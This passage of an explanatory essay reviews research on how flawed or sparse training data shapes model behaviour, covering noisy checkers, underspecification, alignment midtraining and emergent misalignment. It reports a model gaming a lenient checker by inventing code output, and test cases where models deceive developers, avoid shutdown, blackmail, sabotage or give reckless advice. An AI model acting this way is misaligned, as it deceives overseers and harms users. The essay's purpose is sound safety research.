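In reinforcement learning, the mistakes are in the scores given to the model's answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately faulty checker. Random scoring mistakes mostly slowed learning. Consistently rejecting right answers written in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the models learned to use another format. Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted anything containing the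 word "python", a model began writing code and making up the output. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that this model's score ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

The number of mistakes a checker made did not reliably predict how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but did more harm. Models also differ in how well they tolerate random mistakes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

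Real datasets can be worse than these experiments assume. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took 600 examples from a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction, and they found that 372 (62%) were wrong. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is the most direct evidence here for the value of correctness, because the number of examples and the questions' subjects stayed the same.

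Zhu and Kang also re-examined earlier claims that reinforcement learning works nearly as well with entirely wrong answers as with right ones. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers in that work turned out to be right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9% lower on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, than models trained on clean data, and no better than models rewarded only for correct format. This fits the experiments on elicitation, in which Qwen improved even when the rewards contained no information about the right answer.

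Consistent mistakes can do less harm than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), shifting people's ratings systematically made almost no difference to a model that learned to score responses, while random changes to the ratings made it steadily worse. This is probably because a systematic shift mostly preserves the order of the ratings. If every customer gives one star too many, the ratings still mostly show which replies they liked best. Consistent mistakes do harm when they change what the model is supposed to learn.

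A small clean set can also help a developer use a large dirty one. Driss and colleagues started with 155,577 human comparisons of chatbot answers, some of them careless or inconsistent, and 6,796 checked comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Their method gave each comparison in the large set a weight, then repeatedly adjusted the weights so that a model trained on the weighted data would do better on the checked set. On further checked examples, the final model's loss was 15% lower than with equal weights. It also did better than several methods that discard the least helpful examples. This approach differs from few-shot learning because the model still learns mostly from the large set, and because it used thousands of checked examples.

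### When perfect examples teach badly

A correct, skilful example can still leave out what a learner needs. In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn from recordings of people operating them remotely. A skilled operator putting a cap on a pen moves smoothly towards the pen, makes a tiny adjustment and finishes. About 90% of the recording shows the easy approach, so it contains little of the final alignment and almost nothing about what to do if the cap is crooked.

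Liu and colleagues therefore asked operators to slow down near the end, make small corrections, and sometimes approach at a slight angle before recovering. For each of six tasks, they collected 100 of these deliberate demonstrations and 100 fluent ones, then tested robots trained on each kind 15 times. Robots trained on the fluent demonstrations succeeded in 44.4% of attempts, and those trained on the deliberate ones succeeded in 56.7%. On the pen cap task, successes rose from 4 out of 15 to 7 out of 15. The overall difference is only 11 successes in 90 attempts, so some of it could be luck. But a different robot model also improved, from 10.0% to 36.7% on the two hardest tasks.

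The deliberate demonstrations were longer, so the robots might have done better only because they had more training on the difficult part. To check this, Liu and colleagues repeated the last part of the fluent demonstrations during training until it counted for nearly as much as in the deliberate ones. This raised the success rate to only 48.9%. Repetition can't show a robot how to recover from a mistake that no operator made, and they attribute the rest of the improvement to the deliberate demonstrations' better coverage of recoveries.

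The shopkeeper could make the same mistake by choosing only her smoothest exchanges. If each of her five customers accepted the first reply, the model has no example of what to do when a customer writes back angrier. An exchange in which an employee misunderstood a complaint, apologised and put it right might teach the model more.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured what each demonstration contributed to a robot's performance. They trained the robot on all the demonstrations and recorded its successes and failures. Then they estimated how its success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more or less in training. They did this without retraining the robot for each demonstration, by linking each demonstration to the actions it encouraged and those actions to the outcome.

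The value of discarding data depended heavily on the task. In a simulated task called Lift, where a robot arm picks up a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, so most of the data was redundant. In Square, where the robot fits a square nut over a peg, removing almost any demonstration made performance worse. In Transport, a harder task for two arms, some demonstrations hurt performance, and a robot trained on less than a third of the original 300 beat the published result for the full set. People had rated the demonstrations in all three tasks for quality, but the sets with the highest ratings did not always produce the best robots.

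A sensible measure of quality can select the wrong behaviour, as one experiment with a real robot shows. The robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by lifting and repositioning it. Twice as many demonstrations showed sliding as lifting. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the robot failed every time. Quality-based filters kept many of the sliding demonstrations because their more uniform movements looked better. Agia and colleagues' method, CUPID, favoured the lifting demonstrations, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

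CUPID used 25 recorded attempts with the altered bin. One of the quality filters, DemInf, used only the demonstrations, which contained no sign that the weight would change. The other, a variant of CUPID that gave equal weight to a quality score, chose badly despite using the same 25 attempts. The shopkeeper may likewise need to see how her model fails with real customers and judge her examples by that instead of by how polished they look.

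### Cleaning the pretraining data

A good fine-tuning set doesn't remove the faults in the bulk data, so developers also try to clean that data. Programs have to do nearly all of the cleaning.

In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared models that answer questions about pictures. It trained some on a public dataset and otherwise identical ones on its own curated version. For answers of the same length, the curated data raised accuracy by 17.55 percentage points, and the gain was larger for models with 4 billion weights than for those with 1 billion. The curated models were still 4 to 7 points less accurate than Qwen models after the company adjusted for answer length. Overall, its largest model scored 69.1% using about 30 tokens per answer, while the comparable Qwen model scored 70.4% using 1,284.

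A more capable cleaning model does not necessarily produce better data. *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses one model to choose how to clean each pretraining document, for instance by deleting menus and page titles or by having another model rewrite the text. Training results were slightly worse when the model choosing the cleaning steps had 4 billion weights than when it had 0.6 billion. After reading samples, the researchers suspected that the larger model was preserving so much of the original text that the rewriting changed very little.

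Developers can also add text written by models, as Kim and colleagues did with rewritten documents and inserted explanations. This risks model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI output get worse because each copies the mistakes of the one before. Dohmatob and colleagues reproduced this by retraining their ImageNet classifier several times on its own labels. Accuracy fell with each round when they used all the labels, but held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels.

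Dohmatob's later theory suggests that such filtering could require a huge amount of data. In a version where the model predicts a number instead of yes or no, training on everything from a biased source leaves some of the bias in the model however much data there is. A perfect judge can remove that bias by discarding all but a tiny share of the examples, but the remaining error shrinks extremely slowly as data grows. By Dohmatob's formula, a developer who starts with 1,000 examples for every number in an example would need about a trillion for every number to halve the remaining error.

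## Underspecification: what a handful of examples leaves undecided

Suppose the shopkeeper fine-tunes a model on five flawless replies, and it learns to reproduce all of them. In each case the fair reply was also the cheapest. Sending a tracking link costs nothing, and refunding a £12 kettle costs less than arguing about it. The model may have learned to treat customers fairly or to settle complaints as cheaply as possible. She won't find out which until the fair reply is an expensive one, such as refunding a faulty £900 cooker.

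Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the examples equally well but disagree on new cases. The shopkeeper can find a wrong example by checking it, and can detect a model that has learned badly because it will get some of the examples wrong. Neither check reveals underspecification, because the examples are right and the model fits every one. The model will also do well on a test made up of similar complaints, even if it has learned the wrong rule.

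More examples don't help a learner choose between two rules that predict all of them equally well. By Bayes' rule, the learner keeps the preference it started with, whether it sees five examples or five million. Of the 65,536 rules, 1,024 fit the shopkeeper's six examples equally well. An example on which the rules disagree helps far more. If 99% of the example replies follow the right rule, a single refund for an expensive cooker multiplies the odds in favour of fairness by 99.

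### Steiner's question

Charlie Steiner's 2018 Alignment Forum post *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* considers an AI with three parts. The first learns a model of the world from unlabelled data. The second uses a few labelled examples of good behaviour to work out which states of that model count as good. The third chooses actions that lead to those states.

The appeal is that people would need to label very little. *Communicating concepts in value learning*, another forum post, expresses the same hope that a learner could grasp a concept from a few examples and use unlabelled data to fill in the gaps, as people do.

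Steiner objected that human values are "a very small target to hit", and that many other concepts would match the examples about as well. A retrospective, *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019), illustrates this with an ancient Roman. You could teach him what you mean by "horse" with some gestures and broken Latin, because he already has the concept. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler than a horse, but you would have to teach him a lot of science before he could recognise it. How simple a rule is depends on the concepts the learner already has.

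An AI that divides the world differently from us might have a short description for something that merely coincides with goodness in all our examples, and a long one for goodness itself. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability. A rule that is 10 bits shorter then starts out 1,024 times as probable, and no number of examples on which the two rules agree will reduce that advantage.

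Steiner also saw that the rule that fits people's examples best is "the things the humans would give as examples", including their mistakes, and that better concepts would not solve this problem. If someone teaches an AI about strawberries and is once fooled by a plastic one, "things this person takes for strawberries" fits the examples better than "strawberries" does. A more capable learner is more likely to find that rule.

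One possible remedy is for the AI to treat the examples as hints and look for what the person giving them means. Someone who points only at real strawberries probably doesn't want plastic ones. But the AI must first work out which part of the world is that person, and Steiner realised that this is another case of the same problem. He concluded that an AI would need a deep understanding of people before it could learn what they were referring to. He also doubted that there is always one exact concept to find, since what people judge to be good, like what they call a heap, depends on context.

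### Do models already have our concepts?

The best reply to Steiner is that models trained on human data may already divide up the world much as we do. *Alignment By Default* points out that in neural networks trained only to predict, a concept such as "tree" often corresponds to a single unit or a simple combination of a few, even though nobody defined the concept for them. If a language model has an equally simple representation of fairness, five examples might be enough to pick it out.

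*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* extends this reply to values, arguing that a model under pressure to represent the world efficiently should settle on simple concepts. Its guess, though, is that the most natural concept would be something underlying the values we'd be happy for an AI to pursue, not quite those values themselves.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the reply for common concepts. Researchers had a model label examples itself, keeping a new label if it improved an overall score. On a variety of tasks, this worked at least as well as training on human labels. But the method did no better than chance when the goal was an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, because nothing in the data pointed to that preference.

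The evidence on values is more mixed. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They scored each change as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. If a model chose the honest action in 60% of test scenarios before it was trained on kindness and 70% afterwards, kindness would score 0.25 for honesty.

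They then tried to predict these scores from how similar two values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value did better, at 0.45. The pattern of similarities was also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so models seem to organise values in a common way, though not necessarily the way people do. A simple text-comparison program measured the similarity of the descriptions, so people might predict the effects better than 0.05 suggests. But Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic unexpectedly made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

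A model can also have a concept without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Steiner's imagined AI acts on whatever it classifies as good, but fine-tuning has to determine which of a language model's many concepts will govern its behaviour.

### Two motives that agree on every example

Baines, Bostock and colleagues studied this choice directly in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning, and uses documents written to influence how the model later generalises. It is meant to supply a prior that resolves whatever the fine-tuning examples leave open.

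One experiment used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents described clerks who followed a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and has any specialty the voyage requires. Among qualified crews, the job goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for breaking ties. The charter contains nothing about cost. Another set of documents described clerks who maximised profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote. A control model was trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

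All the models were then given some general training in following instructions, and then trained on 8,192 examples of crew assignments. In the ambiguous examples, both motives led to the same choice. One voyage needed three sailors for five days and had a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest had a skill level of 5 and would have cost 405 coins. The other four crews had skill levels of 2 or 3 and would have cost between 510 and 890 coins, so Kest was both the only qualified crew and the cheapest. If Kest had charged 200 coins more, a clerk following the charter would still have hired it, but a clerk maximising profit would have hired the crew that cost 510.

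Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the motives would lead to different decisions. The table shows the share of GLM-4.5-Air's decisions that followed the charter after 190 million tokens of midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with about 110 billion weights.

| Fine-tuning examples | Unrelated midtraining | Charter midtraining | Profit midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 37% | 90% | 5% |
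| 164 (2%) favoured profit | 5% | 13% | 0% |
| 164 (2%) favoured the charter | 77% | 92% | 38% |
| All favoured the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined which motive the model adopted. After training on the same 8,192 examples, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another, with different midtraining, followed it 5% of the time. This is strong evidence that examples can leave a model's motive undecided and that its prior can then determine which one it adopts.

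Replacing 164 of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Increasing the midtraining to a billion tokens raised that figure only to 17%. Using 164 examples that favoured the charter had a weaker effect in this model, and the profit-midtrained version still chose profit slightly more often, by 46% to 38%. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the same change reversed the preference, to 78% for the charter and 17% for profit.

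The other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about which motive was right, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning evidence on that question. This makes the result less strange than the 2% figure suggests. A Bayesian learner would also change its conclusion after 164 clear cases unless its prior was extremely strong. The result weakens the case for relying on midtraining to protect a model from flaws in its later training.

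A small number of examples can also help the developer. Without any charter documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77%. This may be the study's most encouraging result for someone with a small budget, because it came from a small number of cases in which the right and wrong motives led to different choices. But Baines and colleagues knew which two motives they were comparing and could generate such cases automatically. The shopkeeper would have to think of the cheap-settlement rule before she could look for an example that ruled it out.

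Asking the models what they preferred did not reveal how they would decide. Two charter-midtrained models, one that had seen only ambiguous examples and one that had seen 2% profit examples, knew the charter about equally well and said at similar rates that they preferred following rules to making money. But as the charter's crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest crew, the first model kept choosing it, while the second did so less and less.

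Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of midtraining. Baines and colleagues rewarded another Google model, Gemma 4 26B, for correct choices in ambiguous cases. When it answered without reasoning first, its choices came to favour profit whether or not it had been midtrained on text about the charter, and the two versions differed by only 8 percentage points. When it reasoned first, the charter-midtrained version sometimes quoted the charter word for word to narrow down the crews, but then picked the cheapest.

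The main setting in these experiments is artificial and simple, and most of the figures come from a single training run. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used. But the effect of the 164 profit examples appeared in all three of the larger models they tested this way, while midtraining had no effect on a model with 4 billion weights.

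### Rules that no example demonstrates

Examples can also leave a rule undecided if it never affects the answer. Seven clauses of the charter could determine which crew to choose. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples that favoured the charter. Two clauses never affected the answer in these examples: the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break based on how often a crew had recently deferred a job. The charter-midtrained models had read about all seven clauses.

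Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without charter midtraining. On the two clauses the examples didn't show, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Documents about a rule evidently help when the examples leave it out, but a dispatcher who followed the weekly limit only half the time would be too unreliable to use.

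Many of the documents contained worked cases, which are much like examples themselves. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the gains from midtraining shrank in both models. They also tested Gemma 3 12B with ambiguous fine-tuning, where midtraining raised charter-following from 22% to 65% with the worked cases, but only to 37% when descriptions replaced them for every clause. Part of the improvement that seemed to come from learning principles therefore came from the additional examples.

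In a second setting, the researchers invented Python 4, a version of Python with odd rules, and fine-tuned models on programs that used only four of those rules. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, after midtraining on 200 million tokens about the language, used each group of rules in problems designed to require them.

| Fine-tuning examples | Four demonstrated rules | Four other rules |
|---|---|---|
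| None | 76% | 75% |
| 256 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 50% |

As the model got better at the demonstrated rules, it stopped using some of the other rules it had learned from documents. The reasoning from the number game may explain this. If a thousand programs never use a feature, a learner may conclude that programmers in this language avoid it. The shopkeeper's model could draw the same kind of conclusion from replies that never mention a manager.

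### Other tests of midtraining

The most favourable result comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and asked them what an AI assistant would do when it could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. Each question had one acceptable answer and one misaligned answer, which went against the developers' intentions. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was documents about AIs that behaved well in such situations, the figure fell to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced it only to 31%.

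There were on average 2,815 documents for each question, so the training material closely matched the test. But the rate of misaligned answers also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions that had no documents written for them. The difference lasted through later training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

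In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers then tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The documents still affected answers to the multiple-choice questions, though less. In tests where the model carried out tasks, it made no difference on average whether it had read about well-behaved AIs, badly behaved ones or neither. On most conversational tests, the model did about equally well after reading about either kind of AI, and at least as well as after reading about neither. The documents may mainly have made the subject of good behaviour more prominent to the model, without determining whether it would behave well or badly.

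Chloe Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that documents explaining a developer's principles affect what a model learns from later examples. Baines and colleagues repeated two of their experiments. In one, some documents connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability and others connected it with America. The fine-tuning examples then showed only a preference for cream cheese. If the documents change how the model interprets the examples, the two together should do more than their separate effects added up:

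T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

where T is how strongly the model favours affordable or American things in general. Across six models and two traits, this was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases and marginally so in a seventh. Midtraining can therefore change how a model extends its examples, but not dependably.

Midtraining did better in the other experiment than in the one with the trading ships. This experiment measured how often Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in simulated work. After midtraining and good examples, the rate was 6%. When 2% of the examples contradicted the principles, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model given the same examples without midtraining. With 20% bad examples, it reached 67%, the same as before the midtraining and the examples, but still lower than without midtraining.

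Whether the effects last may depend on what the model learns next. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

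Anthropic got better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the company's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Tice and colleagues' later training also included safety examples, whereas OpenAI's did not. The evidence so far is consistent with the idea that a prior learned from documents survives later training that agrees with it, and otherwise weakens or is overridden.

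### Giving reasons as well as examples

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether examples work better when they include reasons. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from using unethical means to reach its goals in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI had a similar opportunity and didn't take it reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%.

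The researchers got the same improvement from a tenth as much text, 3 million tokens, using quite different examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This is better evidence that the model had learned something general, because giving advice is unlike the tests, in which the AI itself was tempted. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. When they skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct stayed at 19%.

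Reasons can narrow the choice of rule because they add evidence to cases that are otherwise ambiguous. The probability of an example under a rule is

P(reply and reason | rule) = P(reply | rule) × P(reason | reply, rule)

A refund for a £12 kettle is equally likely whether the shop cares about fairness or only wants to settle complaints cheaply. If the reply adds that the customer is entitled to a refund whatever the kettle cost, that explanation fits fairness better. The shopkeeper can then rule out the cheap-settlement rule without waiting for a complaint about something more expensive, such as a cooker.

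This assumes that the model connects the reasons it gives with what it does, but Baines and colleagues found that it may not. Adding short phrases to the crew assignments, such as a sign-off stating that the clerk had acted under the charter, had no strong effect on later choices. A model can easily learn a stock phrase as part of the format. The replies in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments weighed up the options, so a model that learned to write them had to practise reaching the decision from the reasons. However, those experiments didn't isolate this difference, and they used a much more capable model.

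Using a wider variety of cases can help too, since fewer wrong rules fit all of them. Kutasov and colleagues saw somewhat faster improvement when they varied the instructions and tools in reinforcement learning, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. In a much larger undertaking than choosing five good replies, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They found improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields they hadn't used for training.

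When the shopkeeper can state a rule exactly, she may do better to put it in the prompt. Baines and colleagues found that giving the charter-midtrained Gemma 3 27B the charter's rules in full made a significant difference, while reminding it that it was a dispatcher or telling it to follow the charter by name did not.

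## Contamination: how few bad examples change behaviour

A learner that generalises strongly from a few good examples may do the same from a few bad ones. Suppose the shopkeeper takes her four examples from the wrong folder, and all of them are polite brush-offs. If a shop that despises its customers is five times as likely as a decent shop to send each one, the four replies multiply the odds that they came from such a shop by 625, the same factor by which four numbers raised the odds of "multiples of ten" in the number game.

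More often, a set of examples is mostly good but includes a few bad ones, which researchers call contamination. The damage depends on what the model infers from the bad examples. It might copy a dismissive reply only in similar cases, or it might draw a conclusion about the kind of business it works for.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated questions is called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had chosen for their interesting results,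 and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. A security flaw slipped into a customer's program is evidence of a careless or malicious programmer, but an honest teacher might well write the same code for a class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author.

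Later work complicates this comparison. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version did misbehave if the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tried both versions on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the teaching version produced 4.5% to 8.0%.

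Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on the car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the examples is more likely to miss it.

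### The smallest sets that do damage

Six thousand examples is a large number, and all of them were bad. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied how soon the effect appears. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. After 1,024 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had reached at least 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code, but it showed no measurable misalignment on other subjects until later in training.

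Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early, which kept 93% of the task performance on average. This protects behaviour on unrelated questions, but by that point the model has already learned to write insecure code. If the shopkeeper's examples contained brush-offs, her model would still learn to brush customers off even if she stopped training early.

About a hundred examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added 1% of examples from public safety datasets. After training on the tasks alone, Llama3-8B gave unsafe answers to 20.2% of harmful requests on average. Adding random examples from BeaverTails, which were meant to improve safety, raised this to 59.2%. On one commonsense reasoning task, about 100 such examples among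 some 10,000 raised the unsafe rate from 16% to 79%. The researchers suspect that noisy examples in BeaverTails caused the increase, since random examples from another dataset, Aegis, lowered the average to 7.5%. This is a narrower effect than emergent misalignment, because the added examples and the test were both about harmful requests. In the experiments with the trading ships, 2% of conflicting examples were also enough to change which motive a model followed.

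The smallest sets of bad examples that change behaviour are those placed in the prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as earlier questions and answers for the model to continue. In one misaligned answer, the model told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their remaining social support.

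The request to continue the pattern mattered as much as the advice. Asking the model to follow the style of the documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68% when the documents gave bad financial advice. The same request with safe advice produced no misaligned answers on a stricter set of questions. This is a problem for the shopkeeper, because a few-shot prompt is itself a request to continue a pattern. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a system message telling the model to treat the examples as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero, but it would presumably stop a model from following good examples too.

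With the financial advice, the difference was greatest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller difference, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. All the examples in each prompt were bad, so the experiment doesn't show what one bad example does among several good ones.

Other research has found that roughly the same number of bad documents can affect models of different sizes, so bad documents may be harmful even when they make up a tiny percentage of a large training set.

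### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model already has a general idea of a bad character, and the examples activate it. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into components and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for writing insecure code, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

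Nadaf tested whether such a persona exists before the bad training begins. He had the Qwen model read the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. For four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in much the same few directions, overlapping 657 times as much as random directions would.

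He then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had no training on bad advice, raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the persona was already there, but weaker evidence that the treatment is a cure. The treated model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training set, so the treatment may have prevented it from learning that advice at all, not just from generalising it. Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All of this evidence comes from one model.

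If the persona account is right, emergent misalignment is a kind of elicitation, which would explain why it can take so few examples. The account also suggests that harmful data should cause more misalignment than data that is merely wrong. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two models and found that training on replies written in an evil character caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. The incorrect advice reduced the models' general knowledge, while the evil replies barely changed it. But the evil replies were also more openly malicious, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of character from the effect of how much harm each example contained.

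The training run, the model's prior and the data all affect how far bad examples change behaviour beyond the training task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that models that fitted the bad examples more closely usually became more misaligned. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that had learned the task equally well with much less misalignment. The model's internal activity when it read the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it answered them afterwards, so its prior makes it more likely to answer some questions badly. In models trained on real answers to chemistry questions, the answers that users had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular ones caused some.

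### What the usual test misses

Most of this research scores a model with one number, the share of its answers that another model judges misaligned, often on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of behaviour separately:

- abusive content
- hostility to humanity
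- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination (making things up)
- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)

It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Each score is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that fine-tuning closed, so a model that deceives in 50% of tests before training and 70% afterwards scores 0.4. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues used the same measure for values, but here a higher score is worse.

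Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets. The older score predicted the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but it predicted poorly which behaviours changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical older scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the older questions but 0.18 on discrimination. Gemma-4-31B seemed fairly resistant, with an average of 0.079 across all behaviours, but it scored 0.425 on deception.

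A model that passes the eight questions may therefore still have become more deceptive. The new figures have weaknesses too. Each comes from a single training run, and the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The benchmark results also show no clear link between the effect and model size among models of 4 to 70 billion weights, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only above 200 billion. They measured the effect of insecure code, one of the weaker triggers.

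### How much wrong data a model tolerates

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a safe proportion of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others, though the code sets had only obvious errors. Another model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions on each subject. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that performance falls dramatically once 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, and that models need at least 50% correct data to recover.

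Their own results don't show this. The table shows how many of roughly 100 answers were graded poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

| Wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10% to 25% wrong data, the models gave about as few bad answers as the original GPT-4o, and one section of the paper describes the effect as insignificant. The steep losses came when half the data or more was wrong.

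GPT-4o gave 89 excellent answers about finance before fine-tuning and 16 after fine-tuning on data that was 10% wrong, when most of the rest were graded good. But Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, and the point marked "100% correct" on their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The training answers may have been plainer than GPT-4o's own, in which case training on entirely correct answers would have lowered the grades too. The paper also prints the same table of moral scores for health as for finance, so at least one is probably a mistake.

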